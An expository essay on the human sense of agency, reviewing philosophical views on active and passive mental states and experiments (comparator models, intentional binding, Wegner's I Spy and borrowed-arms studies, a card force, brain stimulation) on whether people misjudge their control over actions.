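Strawson would probably be unmoved, because once Nora understands the statements she has no option but to believe her brother innocent. This is what he meant by a rational reflex. Hieronymi can answer that Nora's mind was changed by her own grasp of the evidence, not by a knock on the head or a pill. That difference makes "I changed my mind" a fair description, but it doesn't give Nora a choice. Boyle reports that the philosopher Thomas Pink also objects to basing moral responsibility on responsiveness to reasons, because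 people would then be responsible for their beliefs, desires and emotions as well as their actions. Nora can be active in believing something without being to blame for it in the way she would be for a theft.

### Desires that a person disowns

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew the line between active and passive differently. In *Identification and Externality* (1977), he observed that not every movement of a person's body is one the person makes, and he argued that something similar is true of feelings and desires. He described a man who suddenly loses his temper in a friendly conversation, throws dishes and books, and afterwards says that the feelings came over him from nowhere and that he wasn't himself. Frankfurt allowed that such an excuse can be insincere, but he thought it could also be accurate, because anger that occurs in a man's own mind can still be external to him.

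Frankfurt had already discussed a similar case in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), that of a drug addict who craves his drug but doesn't want the craving to move him to act. Frankfurt held that when this addict gives in, a force other than his own moves him, whereas an addict who is perfectly happy with an equally irresistible craving acts on a desire of his own. Spinoza would have called both cravings passions because both have outside causes, but Frankfurt's criterion is whether the person identifies with the desire.

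Identifying with a desire is hard to define. The addict's disapproval of his craving could itself be external, for instance if he had absorbed it from strict parents and never accepted it. If he approves of his disapproval, that approval could be external too. Frankfurt suggested that people end this regress by deciding which desires to count as their own. His theory therefore requires that deciding is something people do, which Strawson and Carruthers deny.

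### Claiming to be carried away

Terence Penelhum, whose work Frankfurt was answering, had objected that people who treat their own desires as foreign are evading responsibility for them. Jean-Paul Sartre made this kind of evasion central to his account of bad faith, a form of self-deception, in *Being and Nothingness* (1943). In one of his examples, a man takes a woman's hand on a first date. Leaving it there would encourage him, but withdrawing it would spoil the evening. She leaves it there without noticing, and talks about lofty subjects while her hand lies in his like an object. In a lecture two years later, Sartre denied that a great passion sweeps people into their actions, and held them responsible for the passion itself.

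Sartre also recognized the opposite evasion, in which people treat their past or their circumstances as if these did not constrain them. His example of the date has the same weakness as Bayle's weathervane. The author stipulates the mistake, so the example can't show how often people evade decisions in the way it describes.

The American philosopher Robert Solomon argued in *Emotions and Choice* (1973) that emotions are judgments. A man who is angry with John for stealing his car judges that John has wronged him. If the man learns that John didn't take the car, he can't stay angry with John for taking it, whereas learning a fact wouldn't make a headache disappear. Solomon concluded that people make themselves angry and are wrong to speak of anger as something that overcomes them.

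Solomon's example shows that anger can respond to reasons, but it doesn't show that people choose it. The man can't become angry with John at will, just as Nora can't simply decide to trust her brother. Some emotions also persist after the judgment has gone, as when someone still fears a spider they know is harmless. Solomon later accepted that people control some emotions much more than others.

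The psychoanalyst Roy Schafer found the same evasion in everyday speech. In *A New Language for Psychoanalysis* (1976), he used the term "disclaimed action" for expressions such as "the impulse seized me", which present something a person does as something that happens to her. He wanted analysts to describe mental life with verbs and adverbs, so that a patient would say he had thought angrily about his father instead of saying that anger welled up in him. Schafer's reason was partly practical, since a patient who sees his hostility as a force that overtakes him has little cause to ask what he is doing and why. But an active verb doesn't show that the person had control. Someone who says "I panicked" may have been unable to prevent it, and a therapist who insists on such wording could lead patients to claim more control than they have.

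In *The Passivity of Emotions* (1986), Robert Gordon defended the ordinary way of speaking about emotions. He noticed that many English words for emotional states, such as "amused", "annoyed", "embarrassed" and "frightened", come from verbs for what something does to a person. If a noise frightened her, her fear is passive in the sense that the noise acted on her. This doesn't mean she was helpless. Although a horror film acts on its viewer, she can go in order to be frightened and leave when she has had enough.

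This answers much of the charge. "His remark annoyed me" is a claim about what caused the annoyance, and it can be true. The speaker attributes too little control to herself only if she adds that she couldn't help being annoyed, when in fact a moment's thought about what he meant would have calmed her down. Solomon's argument counts only against that added claim.

### Three standards, three verdicts

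These disputes involve three standards of mental activity. Strawson requires voluntary choice, Hieronymi requires responsiveness to reasons, and Frankfurt requires endorsement. The same state can meet one standard and fail another.

| State of mind | Does she choose it? | Does it respond to her reasons? | Does she endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silently rehearsing a speech | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nora's belief that her brother is innocent | No | Yes | Yes |
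| Justified anger that she wants no part of | No | Yes | No |
| A tune that she is glad to have in her head | No | No | Yes |
| A craving that she is fighting | No | No | No |

If the woman with the justified anger says "it just came over me", she is right by the standard of choice, because she didn't choose to be angry. She is wrong by the standard of reasons, because her anger is active in that sense: it depends on her view of what happened and would fade if she changed that view. She is right again by the standard of endorsement. Nora could make the opposite mistake about her belief. "I made up my mind" overstates how active she was if activity requires choice, but is accurate if activity requires only responsiveness to reasons or endorsement.

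As with Spinoza's definition of acting, a strict standard makes overestimation look common. If only chosen thoughts are active, people have many chances to overestimate their control and few to underestimate it. If responsiveness to reasons is enough, many more beliefs and emotions are active, and people who say that these simply happen to them are often wrong. Whether people overestimate their control also depends on what they mean. A woman who says "I've changed my mind about him" is probably not claiming to have picked a new opinion at will, so Strawson's argument doesn't show that she is mistaken.

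The standards also differ in how easy it is to check a person's claim. An experimenter can ask someone to stop a train of thought and see whether she succeeds, or give her new evidence and see whether her belief changes. Endorsement is harder to test. Frankfurt suggested that deciding to disown a desire makes it external. If so, a woman who sincerely disowns a craving helps to make her own report true, and she can be wrong only if she has misjudged her own attitude towards the craving.

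## How does the mind judge that an action was its own?

The two best-known explanations of how people recognize their own movements are the comparator model and the theory of apparent mental causation. According to the first, people rely on the signals the brain uses to control the body. According to the second, they rely on whether a fitting thought came just before the movement.

### Predicted and actual feedback

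The comparator model grew out of research on motor control. Suppose a woman wants to lift her hand from her lap. *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations* and *The Brain in (Willed) Action* describe roughly these steps:

1. Her brain compares the goal, a raised hand, with an estimate of where the hand is now.
2. An "inverse model" works out a motor command that should close the gap, and the command goes to the muscles.
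3. A copy of the command, called the efference copy, goes to a "forward model", which predicts what she will feel and see as the hand rises.
4. The hand moves, and actual feedback arrives from her joints, skin and eyes.
5. A comparator checks the feedback against the prediction. If they match, she experiences the movement as her own. If they differ, her sense of agency weakens or disappears.

The German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz used a similar idea in the nineteenth century to explain why a room seems still when people move their eyes, although its image sweeps across the retina. The command to the eye muscles lets the brain predict the sweep and discount it. When people gently push the side of an eyeball through the lid, the brain sends no such command, so the room appears to jump.

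If a friend lifts the woman's hand, her brain receives feedback without having sent a command, so she correctly feels that the movement happened to her. Under this model, such judgments can also go wrong in several ways.

| What goes wrong | What the comparator registers | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The forward model predicts badly | A mismatch, though she made the movement | Under-attribution |
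| Something delays or distorts the feedback | A mismatch, though she is in control | Under-attribution |
| Another person's movement resembles the one she is making | A match, though she did not cause what she sees | Over-attribution |
| The comparison is too coarse | A match, despite a real difference | Over-attribution |

Bad predictions are a common explanation for delusions of control, in which people believe that an outside force moves their bodies. In Yon and colleagues' experiment, people could make the opposite error and believe that they controlled replayed circles that happened to match their hand's movement.

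In the model, a perfect match leaves no difference between prediction and feedback, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive feeling of having acted. Perhaps people treat their movements as their own by default and notice only when something is wrong. That would fit Moore's description of the feeling of agency as a background buzz. It would also make people likely to attribute too much to themselves whenever a mismatch was too small to notice.

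### Correcting a movement without noticing

People fail to notice some mismatches even while correcting them. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects*, asked people to draw lines straight ahead with a stylus. A mirror hid the drawing hand and showed a line from a computer screen instead. On some trials the computer tilted this line to the left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees. People steered their hands the other way, so the line they saw came out straight.

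After each trial, participants said which direction they thought their hand had moved, and they grossly underestimated how far it had strayed. Nine people got the direction of the deviation wrong, and only four got it right. In a second session they drew the direction with their eyes closed instead of describing it, and they did poorly again, so the problem was not just putting the direction into words.

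The participants' steering shows that their brains registered the mismatch, but their answers show that they were barely aware of it. They thought their hand had moved straight and overlooked their own sideways correction. Fourneret and Jeannerod asked where the hand had gone, not who had moved it, so the experiment can't show how often people misjudge agency.

People notice larger distortions more easily. *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation* describes a tracking experiment in which people could not tell a 20-degree rotation from no rotation, although it made their movements less accurate. They did notice a 60-degree rotation. A comparator that explains what people report therefore needs a much higher threshold than one that corrects their movements.

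### Inferring that a thought caused an act

*Apparent Mental Causation* (Wegner and Wheatley, 1999) describes someone who looks at a tree on a windless day and thinks that a particular branch is about to move. It moves, and later it moves again just as she thinks of it. Wegner and Wheatley suggest that she would probably feel that she was somehow moving the branch. They argue that the same happens with our own limbs. A person has an idea of what her arm will do, sees it happen, and infers that her thought caused the movement. The feeling of having willed the movement comes from this inference, which depends on three conditions.

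Priority means that the thought comes shortly before the act. Wegner and Wheatley guessed that the longest the gap could be was between 3 seconds, about as long as the mind stays on one thing, and 30 seconds, about as long as people can hold something in memory without rehearsing it. Someone who absentmindedly drives to work on her day off would have little sense of having willed the trip, because no thought of going there came first.

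The thought also has to fit the act, which they call consistency. When a man dangles a weight on a chain, it often seems to swing by itself. His hand moves it, but a push one way can send the weight the other, so he can't easily match its motion to anything he intended.

Exclusivity means that no other likely cause is apparent. If you noticed a lumberjack shaking the branch, you would stop believing that your thought had moved it. Other people can weaken the feeling of will in the same way, and so can a person's own habits and emotions, if she notices them and thinks they caused what she did.

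Like the comparator model, this theory allows for errors in both directions, but it predicts them in different situations. In Wegner and Wheatley's shared-cursor experiment, the participant sent no command to stop the cursor, so a comparator would have had no matching prediction, yet hearing the picture's name made her more likely to claim the stop as her own. In the reverse case, the absent-minded driver's movements match her predictions, so the comparator model implies that they feel like hers, whereas Wegner and Wheatley expect her to feel little will. The two theories may be describing different feelings, since the driver can be surprised to find herself at the office without suspecting that somebody else drove.

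Wegner and Wheatley add that an unconscious process may produce both the thought and the act, much as the wind produced both in Bayle's weathervane. Wegner later wrote that conscious will indicates what people think they caused, not how the action came about. But a fallible inference can still be right most of the time, and a thought that precedes an act and fits it is often a real cause when there is no other apparent cause.

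### Weighing the evidence

Some reports are hard for both theories to explain. Desmurget and colleagues (2009) electrically stimulated the brains of seven patients during surgery. Stimulating the inferior parietal region, towards the back of the brain, made patients feel an intention to move. With a stronger current, they reported that they had moved, although the researchers detected no movement. When the researchers stimulated the premotor region, further forward, a strong enough current moved the patients' bodies, but the patients did not feel themselves move.

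Moore and Fletcher (2012) argue in *Sense of agency in health and disease* that neither theory explains the movements that patients only imagined. The comparator had no movement to compare with a prediction, and there was no action for a prior thought to explain. The result is even harder for the comparator model to explain because a motionless arm still sends signals to the brain, so a working comparator should have registered a mismatch. The patients could not see their bodies, however, and Moore and Fletcher expect that sight would have partly corrected both errors.

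In later accounts, the mind combines several kinds of evidence. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen (2008) proposed two steps. The mind first weighs various indicators of agency, of which the match between prediction and feedback is only one, and this produces a feeling of agency. Beliefs and concepts then turn that feeling into a judgment about who acted.

Moore and Fletcher borrow a more exact rule from research on perception. When people judge an object's size by sight and touch, they rely more on whichever is more precise. If experimenters blur what they see, they rely more on touch. The best weight for each cue is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the cue's errors:

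wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / (sum of 1/σ² over all the cues)

Suppose a person has a motor cue with a σ of 1 and an outside cue, such as what she sees on a screen, with a σ of 2. Their values of 1/σ² are 1 and 0.25, which add up to 1.25. The motor cue therefore gets a weight of 1/1.25 = 0.8 and the outside cue gets 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. If the σ of the motor cue rises to 4, its 1/σ² falls to 0.0625, and the weights become 0.2 for the motor cue and 0.8 for the outside cue.

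We can see the effect on her judgment by scoring each cue from 0 ("not my doing") to 10 ("entirely my doing") and multiplying each score by its weight.

| | Precise motor cue (σ = 1) | Noisy motor cue (σ = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the motor cue | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Weight of the outside cue (σ = 2) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Somebody else acted: motor score 2, outside score 9 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| She acted: motor score 9, outside score 2 | 7.6 | 3.4 |

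A person with a precise motor cue judges roughly correctly whether an action was her own, even when outside cues are misleading. If her motor cue is noisy, she claims another person's action or disowns her own, depending on the outside cues. Noise in the motor system can therefore lead to either error, so by itself it does not make people overestimate their control.

People could overestimate their control in general because of a prior, which is an expectation they hold before any evidence arrives. Moore and Fletcher raise the possibility, which they call speculative, that people expect an event to be their own doing when they are unsure. In the simplest version of the calculation, such a prior acts like another cue. If it has a σ of 2, its weight is 0.17 when the motor cue is precise and 0.44 when the motor cue is noisy, so people would overclaim most when their evidence was weakest. Moore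 and Fletcher add that even infants switch flexibly between crediting themselves and crediting others, so experience can probably override such a prior. A strong prior can also make people underestimate their control, as it does for Ouija players who expect a spirit to move the pointer.

The rule is more exact than the evidence for it. It assumes that errors in the cues are independent, which may not be true, and that the cues measure the same thing in the same units. People can estimate a width in centimetres by sight or by touch, but there is no obvious common scale for the feel of a moving arm and the presence of a rival. Moore and Fletcher describe their evidence as indirect and recommend experiments that vary the reliability of two agency cues separately, as researchers have done for sight and touch.

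### Does binding measure agency or causation?

Much of that evidence depends on a measure that doesn't require asking people whether they did something. Haggard and colleagues (2002) had people press a key while watching a rotating clock hand, and a tone followed a quarter of a second later. People judged the press to be slightly later, and the tone slightly earlier, than when each occurred alone. This apparent shortening of the interval is called intentional binding. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger move instead, the two events seemed further apart.

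Researchers have used binding to test both kinds of theory. Moore describes an experiment in which a tone was either likely or less likely to follow a key press. When the tone was likely, people judged the press to be later even on trials without a tone, so predicting the tone was enough to shift their judgment. When it was less likely, their judgment shifted only if the tone sounded, which suggests that the tone changed the perceived time of a press that was already over. Moore and Fletcher discuss another experiment, in which prompting people with the effect of a movement influenced binding more when they did not control the movement themselves, as the weighting rule predicts.

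These results support theories of agency only if binding reflects agency. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) describes an alternative, in which the brain perceives events as closer together in time when it takes them to share a cause. Keisuke Suzuki, Warrick Roseboom and colleagues used virtual reality to test this idea in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019). Participants pressed a virtual button, watched a replay of their own virtual hand pressing it, or saw the button go down by itself. They then estimated the delay before a tone. Binding was as strong when they watched the hand as when they pressed the button. In a follow-up experiment, however, people reported more agency when they pressed it themselves.

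Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, could not reproduce this result. They ran three experiments with 26 people each, using delays of 200, 400 and 800 milliseconds. The third closely followed the original study, and it replayed each person's own recorded movements. The table gives the average estimates of the delay in milliseconds. A shorter estimate means stronger binding.

| | Pressed the button | Watched a hand press it | Saw it move by itself |
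|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 271 | 335 | 308 |
| Experiment 2 | 315 | 351 | 346 |
| Experiment 3 | 378 | 410 | 411 |

Binding was strongest every time for people who pressed the button themselves. Wiesing and Zimmermann first suspected that guesses in the earlier study had drifted towards the middle of the range and hidden the difference. But presenting the delays in blocks, which should have reduced this drift, did not clearly do so. They then tentatively suggested that the earlier study's hand-tracking camera had been less precise.

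Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude that intention, not causation, produces binding, but their results don't rule out a role for causation. A button went down before the tone in all three conditions, so participants could always see a cause. Wiesing and Zimmermann also cite experiments by Marc Buehner in which mechanical causes produced binding without any intention, and intentional actions that did not cause the later event produced none. A perceived cause therefore seems to contribute to binding, and acting voluntarily seems to strengthen it.

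A meta-analysis of 75 studies, *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), fits this reading. It found a modest shift in the perceived time of the action and a large shift in the perceived time of the outcome. Both shifts were greater for more voluntary actions, but the outcome shift also depended on the delay, on which sense detected the outcome and on whether the outcome was pleasant. Binding can therefore change for reasons that have little to do with agency. Wiesing and Zimmermann also cite evidence that people's scores on the clock task and the interval task do not correlate, so results may depend on the method. A difference in binding between two groups is weak evidence that one group overestimates its control, because no amount of binding marks a correct sense of agency.

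### Why one's own actions can feel fainter

Sensory attenuation is another indirect measure, and it follows more closely from the comparator model. People find it hard to tickle themselves, supposedly because the brain predicts the touch and reduces its effect. *The neural network of sensory attenuation*, a meta-analysis of brain scans, found less activity in parts of the right temporal lobe and the right insula for self-produced sensations than for external ones. It also found more activity for self-produced sensations in the right cerebellum, which many researchers think helps to predict the results of movement.

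The evidence is weaker for vision. Cardoso-Leite and colleagues (2010) reported that people were worse at detecting a faint pattern when it was the one their key press usually produced. Schwarz and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate this effect in three larger experiments and did not find it. Attenuation may therefore depend on the sense involved, and researchers can't assume that it accompanies every action people recognize as theirs. Attenuation also shows at most that the brain predicted a sensation. Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants presumably predicted their hand movements well enough to correct them, but still misjudged where their hands had gone.

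### The arm and the ball

The comparator model works best for bodily movements, because people have a lifetime of practice predicting how their limbs will move. It is less clear that the brain could use a copy of a motor command to predict what a thrown ball will do after it leaves the hand. Christensen and Grunbaum suggest that the sense of agency for movements may come mainly from motor signals. If so, it needn't work the same way as the sense of having hit a target.

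Earlier experiments conflict on whether movements or outcomes matter more to people's sense of control. Charalampaki and colleagues describe one by Oishi and colleagues (2018), in which people felt more in control of a delayed cursor if it reached the intended target, however long the delay. In another, by Metcalfe and Greene (2007), disturbances to the cursor's movement affected people's ratings of control more than the number of targets they appeared to hit did. The two experiments altered movements and outcomes in such different ways that their results are hard to compare.

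To avoid this problem, Charalampaki and colleagues adjusted the size of each distortion in their ball-throwing experiment as people played, aiming for about 71 per cent correct answers whether the computer had altered the arm's movement or the ball's flight. Contrary to their prediction, confidence tracked accuracy equally well in both conditions. The correlation between people's scores in the two conditions was only 0.06, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.36, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Electrical activity in the brain as people answered also differed between the conditions. That could mean separate processes were at work, or just that people had seen different kinds of distortion. Because the experiment held accuracy steady, it can't show whether people are better at judging control of their arms or of the ball.

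Mariano and colleagues (2026) used virtual reality to separate people's own movements from the movements they saw. Participants reported more agency when they moved actively than when something else moved them, whether or not their avatar's hands followed the movement. Binding appeared only when the avatar's hands followed and the effect came 200 milliseconds after the action. Someone who looked only at the binding scores could have concluded that participants with an unresponsive avatar had no sense of agency, although these participants still reported more agency when they moved actively.

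## Can people be led to claim movements they did not cause?

Researchers have led people to take credit for movements caused by a stranger's hand, a magnet held over the head or an electric current in the forearm. How much credit people take varies a lot. In the most famous of these experiments, they took only about half the credit for movements they had not caused, and hardly any more for movements they had.

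### The shared cursor

Wegner and Wheatley tested 51 students at the University of Virginia with the shared-cursor task, which they called I Spy. Each student sat across a table from the experimenters' helper, whom she took for another student. Both put their fingertips on a board fixed to a computer mouse and moved it in slow circles, so the cursor wandered over a photograph of about fifty small toys from the picture book I Spy. After 30 seconds, the student heard music through her headphones, signaling her to stop the cursor. She then marked a line that ran from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the experimenters converted her mark into a score from 0 to 100.

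On most trials the helper let the student stop wherever she liked. On four trials the helper heard a countdown and forced the cursor to stop on a particular toy, such as the swan. The student heard that toy's name 30, 5 or 1 seconds before the stop, or 1 second after it. The experimenters had told her that the words were a mild distraction and that her partner heard different ones.

Students gave the forced stops an average score of 52. Wegner and Wheatley showed the averages for the four intervals only as points on a graph, but later writers have given figures for three of them. Shepherd (2015), in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, gives the scores for 30 and 5 seconds, and Reimer, in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, gives the score for 1 second before.

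| When the student heard the toy's name | Average score |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds before a forced stop | 44 |
| 5 seconds before | 60 |
| 1 second before | up to 65 |
| 1 second after | lower again |
| Free stops | 56 |

Wegner and Wheatley used the free stops to check whether hearing a toy's name made students steer towards it themselves. The cursor stopped an average of 7.60 centimetres from a toy when the student had heard its name, and 7.83 centimetres away when she had heard the name of something not on the screen. The difference was no larger than chance would produce. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that students had probably not helped with the forced stops, and that people can feel they willed a movement that their thoughts can't have caused.

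### What a score of 52 means

Nahmias (2005), in *Agency, authorship, and illusion*, objects that a well-timed word raised students' scores only from about 45 to about 60. Students rated themselves somewhere in the middle of the scale and did not say that they had made the forced stops intentionally.

The free stops are just as much of a problem for Wegner and Wheatley. Reimer quotes the philosopher Sven Walter's point that a stop the student intended ought to score 100, yet free stops scored only 56. Students gave themselves almost as little credit for their own stops as for the helper's. This looks more like poor sensitivity to who caused a stop than a strong bias towards claiming it.

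Students may have claimed too little overall. Each student had four forced trials and either 23 or 32 free ones, so at least 85 per cent of the stops were her own. If we treat the scores as shares of credit, she claimed about 56 per cent. This comparison is rough, because the scores measure how much she intended a stop, not how many stops she made. Still, I Spy is hard to use as evidence that people generally overestimate their control.

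Reimer objects that the student was moving the board too. Her hand was on it the whole time, pushing and responding to pushes, so when she felt it heading for the swan, she had no sure way of telling whether her partner was leading or following her. She may also have taken the question to be about how much her hand had contributed, not whether her thought had caused the stop.

The check on the free stops only partly answers this. When the helper let students choose where to stop, the word alone did not draw them towards a toy. But students said afterwards that they had often searched the screen for the object they had heard named. A student who had just found the swan might well have helped push the board once it was moving that way, and in that case her higher score would be partly accurate.

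Reimer also discusses Wegner's story of how he once moved a joystick in a toy shop while a monkey on the screen hopped over barrels. Wegner believed he was playing until he realized that the machine was only running a demonstration. He described this as thinking he had done something he hadn't done at all. But he really was moving the joystick. He was wrong about an outcome, the joystick's effect on the monkey, and not about his own movement.

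Shepherd argues that even if the students did misjudge some stops, this shows only that the experience of acting can be altered. Visual experience can also be altered in many ways, and it is still generally accurate.

### Would it happen again?

The statistical evidence from I Spy is weak. The helper could not always force the stop, for instance because the cursor was too far from the toy, and Wegner and Wheatley left those trials out. That left between 27 and 40 usable scores for each interval, and only eight students had usable scores for all four. The effect of timing was statistically significant, but not by much (F(1, 47) = 5.00, p ≈ 0.03). There does not seem to be a published direct replication.

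I Spy is also a social priming experiment, a type with a poor record. In these experiments, researchers expose people to a word or an idea and look for an effect on what they do next. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), the best-known example reported in 1996 that people walked more slowly after a prime about old age. The effect was 1.04 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.79 in the same team's repeat, which is very large for such a subtle influence. Another team could not reproduce it in 2012.

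*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of 49 findings. Of the 18 replications whose teams included at least one original author, 12 found a significant effect in the original direction. None of the 52 replications by independent teams did, and their average effect was 0.002 standard deviations.

These failures don't refute I Spy. The students heard each word clearly, and the experimenters were interested in how they judged a stop a few seconds later, not in whether the word changed their behaviour. The experimenters did look for a change in behaviour in the distances on the free stops, but found none, much like the independent replications. But I Spy is a small experiment with a modest effect, and it deserves little weight until an independent team repeats it.

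### Borrowed arms

*Vicarious Agency* (Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman, 2004) describes an experiment in which participants were supposed to keep still. Each participant stood in front of a mirror wearing a smock, with her arms at her sides underneath it. A person hidden behind her reached through the sleeves, so that gloved hands appeared where her own would normally be. The hidden person followed recorded instructions such as "wave hello with your right hand", which some participants also heard. Afterwards, participants rated how much control they had felt over the arms and how far they had consciously willed the movements, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much").

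| What the participant heard | Experiment 1 (33 people) | Experiment 2 (137 people) | Experiment 3 (123 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.05 | 1.74 | 1.82 |
| The right instruction, at the same time as the hidden person | 3.00 | 2.46 | 2.02 |
| A wrong instruction | – | 1.77 | – |
| The right instruction, 3 seconds early | – | – | 2.55 |
| The right instruction, 3 seconds late | – | – | 1.71 |

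Participants who heard the right instruction in time gave higher ratings, but every average in the table is 3 or lower, below the scale's midpoint of 4. Nahmias concludes that these participants felt slightly more control than the others but did not feel that they controlled the arms.

The third experiment is less convincing than its published account suggests. The condition that repeated the earlier experiments, in which participants heard the instruction at the same time as the hidden person, scored only 0.2 points higher than silence. The significant result came from pooling four conditions. In one of these, participants made small copies of the movements under the smock, and they gave the highest rating, 2.87. In another, they tapped their legs at each instruction, which should have interfered with any copying, but they still gave a rating of 2.32. Copying therefore seems to strengthen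 the feeling but not to be necessary for it.

Participants may also give the ratings they think the experimenter wants. Wegner and colleagues therefore measured something harder to fake, which was how much participants' skin sweated when the hidden person snapped a rubber band against his or her own wrist. Before the arm movements, everybody reacted. Afterwards, participants who had heard the right instructions reacted as strongly as before, while the others reacted much less. But the strength of participants' reactions was almost uncorrelated with how much control they reported (a correlation of 0.05), so the reactions may reflect sympathy with the arms more than a feeling of moving them.

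The borrowed-arms result has replicated better than the I Spy result. Cioffi, Cocchini and colleagues (2017), in *Ageing and agency*, ran a modified version of the borrowed-arms experiment twice, with 28 people and then 35. Every participant received both instructions that matched the movements and instructions that didn't. Younger adults gave average control ratings of 3.36 and 3.22 when the instructions matched, compared with 1.39 and 1.25 when they didn't. Because participants experienced both conditions, some may have noticed the contrast and answered accordingly.

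Older adults were much less susceptible. Their ratings were 1.71 and 1.76 with matching instructions and just above 1 without. Yet they found the movements as easy to anticipate as younger adults did. They were also better at counting their own heartbeats and at judging a hand's position with their eyes closed. Cioffi and colleagues suggest that older people rely more on signals from inside the body, which fits the weighting rule described earlier.

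### When people don't know that the hand is someone else's

Everyone in the smock knew that the arms belonged to another person, but people make a much clearer mistake when they don't know that the hand they see is someone else's. Wegner and colleagues describe an experiment from 1963 in which Nielson asked people to put a gloved hand into a box and draw a line. A mirror in the box showed them the experimenter's gloved hand where they expected to see their own. When the experimenter's hand veered to the right, they moved their own hand to the left to correct it, without discovering the trick.

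Patients with apraxia, a disorder of skilled movement, have also mistaken another person's movements for their own. Sirigu and colleagues (1999) asked them to make finger movements, such as crossing the middle finger over the index finger, while watching a video of either their own hand or the experimenter's. When the experimenter's hand made the correct movement, the patients often said it was theirs, though most of them could not make the movement properly.

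People can also be led to claim words they did not say. *Sense of Agency Across Scales and Implications for Self-Awareness* (Veillette, 2025) cites work by Lind and colleagues (2014) in which people said one word and heard themselves saying another. They often failed to notice, and when the researchers asked them to repeat what they had said, some gave the word they had heard.

Nahmias proposed a harsher version of the borrowed arms experiment that would combine these tricks. The experimenter would numb a person's arms and secretly restrain them, while a disguised helper's arms made the movements she was attempting. Nahmias predicted that she would say she had moved her arms. But he suspected that she would be inferring this because nobody else seemed to be there, and would not fully feel that she was acting.

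### A cut that makes no difference

A magician can also get people to claim an effect that their movement didn't have. In the Criss-Cross force, which Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *The apparent action causation*, tested on 210 people, the magician already knows the top card of the deck. The trick goes as follows:

1. The spectator lifts off part of the deck, wherever she likes, and puts it down beside the rest.
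2. The magician lays the rest of the deck crosswise on top of the part she lifted off.
3. After a moment's distraction, the magician removes the upper packet and tells the spectator to take "her" card from the top of the lower one.

That card was on top of the deck from the start, so she would have got it wherever she cut. For comparison, Pailhès and Kuhn gave some people the card they had actually cut to, by stacking the packets the other way round.

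In the first experiment, only 2 of the 30 people with a forced card realized it was forced. They reported about as much control over which card they got as people whose cut did matter, with an overall average of 46.8 out of 100. The data were 3.8 times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did, which is moderate evidence that people can't tell whether their cut mattered.

As in I Spy, the scores were middling even for people whose action did decide the outcome. Some said they gave low ratings because the experimenter had told them which card to take, or because they couldn't see its face. That seems reasonable, since a person who cuts a face-down deck may determine which card she gets but can't aim for a particular one.

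The trick doesn't seem to depend on delay and distraction, though most of the 91 magicians whom Pailhès and Kuhn surveyed thought it did. In a second experiment, with 90 people, the trick worked just as well without either, and only four saw through it. In a third, the experimenters printed a number on the back of every card, so that anyone could follow the top card through the procedure. Even then, only 5 of 30 people noticed that their cut had made no difference. When the experimenters left out the crossing of the packets and just pointed to the wrong card, 14 of 30 noticed. The others said they had expected to get the card they cut to and had not paid attention to the numbers.

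They were mistaken about an outcome. They knew they had cut the deck, and they were right to say they had cut it freely.

### Magnets and electrodes

Experimenters can also interfere with the brain directly, as in the experiment by Brasil-Neto and colleagues described earlier, where a magnet biased which finger people moved. Quick responders chose one finger 80 per cent of the time. If they would otherwise have chosen each finger equally often, the magnet changed about 30 choices in every 100, and they could not tell which ones. They did still move their own fingers, however. Wegner and Wheatley add that the original report doesn't describe in detail how the researchers assessed whether the choices felt voluntary.

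In the brain-surgery study by Desmurget and colleagues, patients who received a strong enough current in the parietal region claimed to have made movements that had not happened. Other researchers have had trouble producing this effect from outside the skull. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* reports that magnetic pulses over motor and premotor areas made people feel illusory movements, but pulses over a parietal area did not. The paper lists several possible reasons: the pulses mostly reached a different part of the parietal region, they lasted half a second instead of four seconds, and one of Desmurget's patients had a tumour near the electrode that could have reorganized the surrounding brain. Stimulation can therefore make people feel a movement that isn't happening, but it is less clear where in the brain it has to act.

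Whether patients claim a movement produced by brain stimulation also depends on which area is stimulated. Bonicalzi and Haggard (2019), in *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, report that stimulating the supplementary motor areas, which help to prepare movements, can produce movements that patients identify as their own. Stimulating the primary motor cortex, which is more directly connected to the muscles, may instead produce movements that patients correctly feel are imposed on them.

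People can also go on believing that they are moving after they have stopped. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* (Fornia et al., 2020), patients who were awake during brain surgery performed a hand movement and reported how it was going, either as they moved or afterwards. Stimulating either the premotor cortex or the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives sensations from the body, interrupted the movement. Only the premotor stimulation left patients unaware that their hand had stopped, so the interruption itself can't explain why they missed it.

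A milder version of this mistake occurs without surgery. *Modulation of Motor Awareness* describes an experiment by Haggard and Magno in which a magnetic pulse over the primary motor cortex considerably delayed people's hand movements but had little effect on when they thought they had moved. Their sense of timing seems to have come largely from preparing the movement and only partly from the hand itself.

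### Beating a person to her own press

If people's awareness of acting depends on what they were about to do, a machine might be able to act for them slightly early without their noticing. Electrodes on the forearm can bend a finger by making its muscles contract. Kasahara and colleagues (2019) adjusted the timing of the current for each user. According to *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* (Nagai, Matsui and colleagues, 2024), this work sped up people's reactions while preserving their sense of agency. In a later experiment, people stayed faster even after the current stopped.

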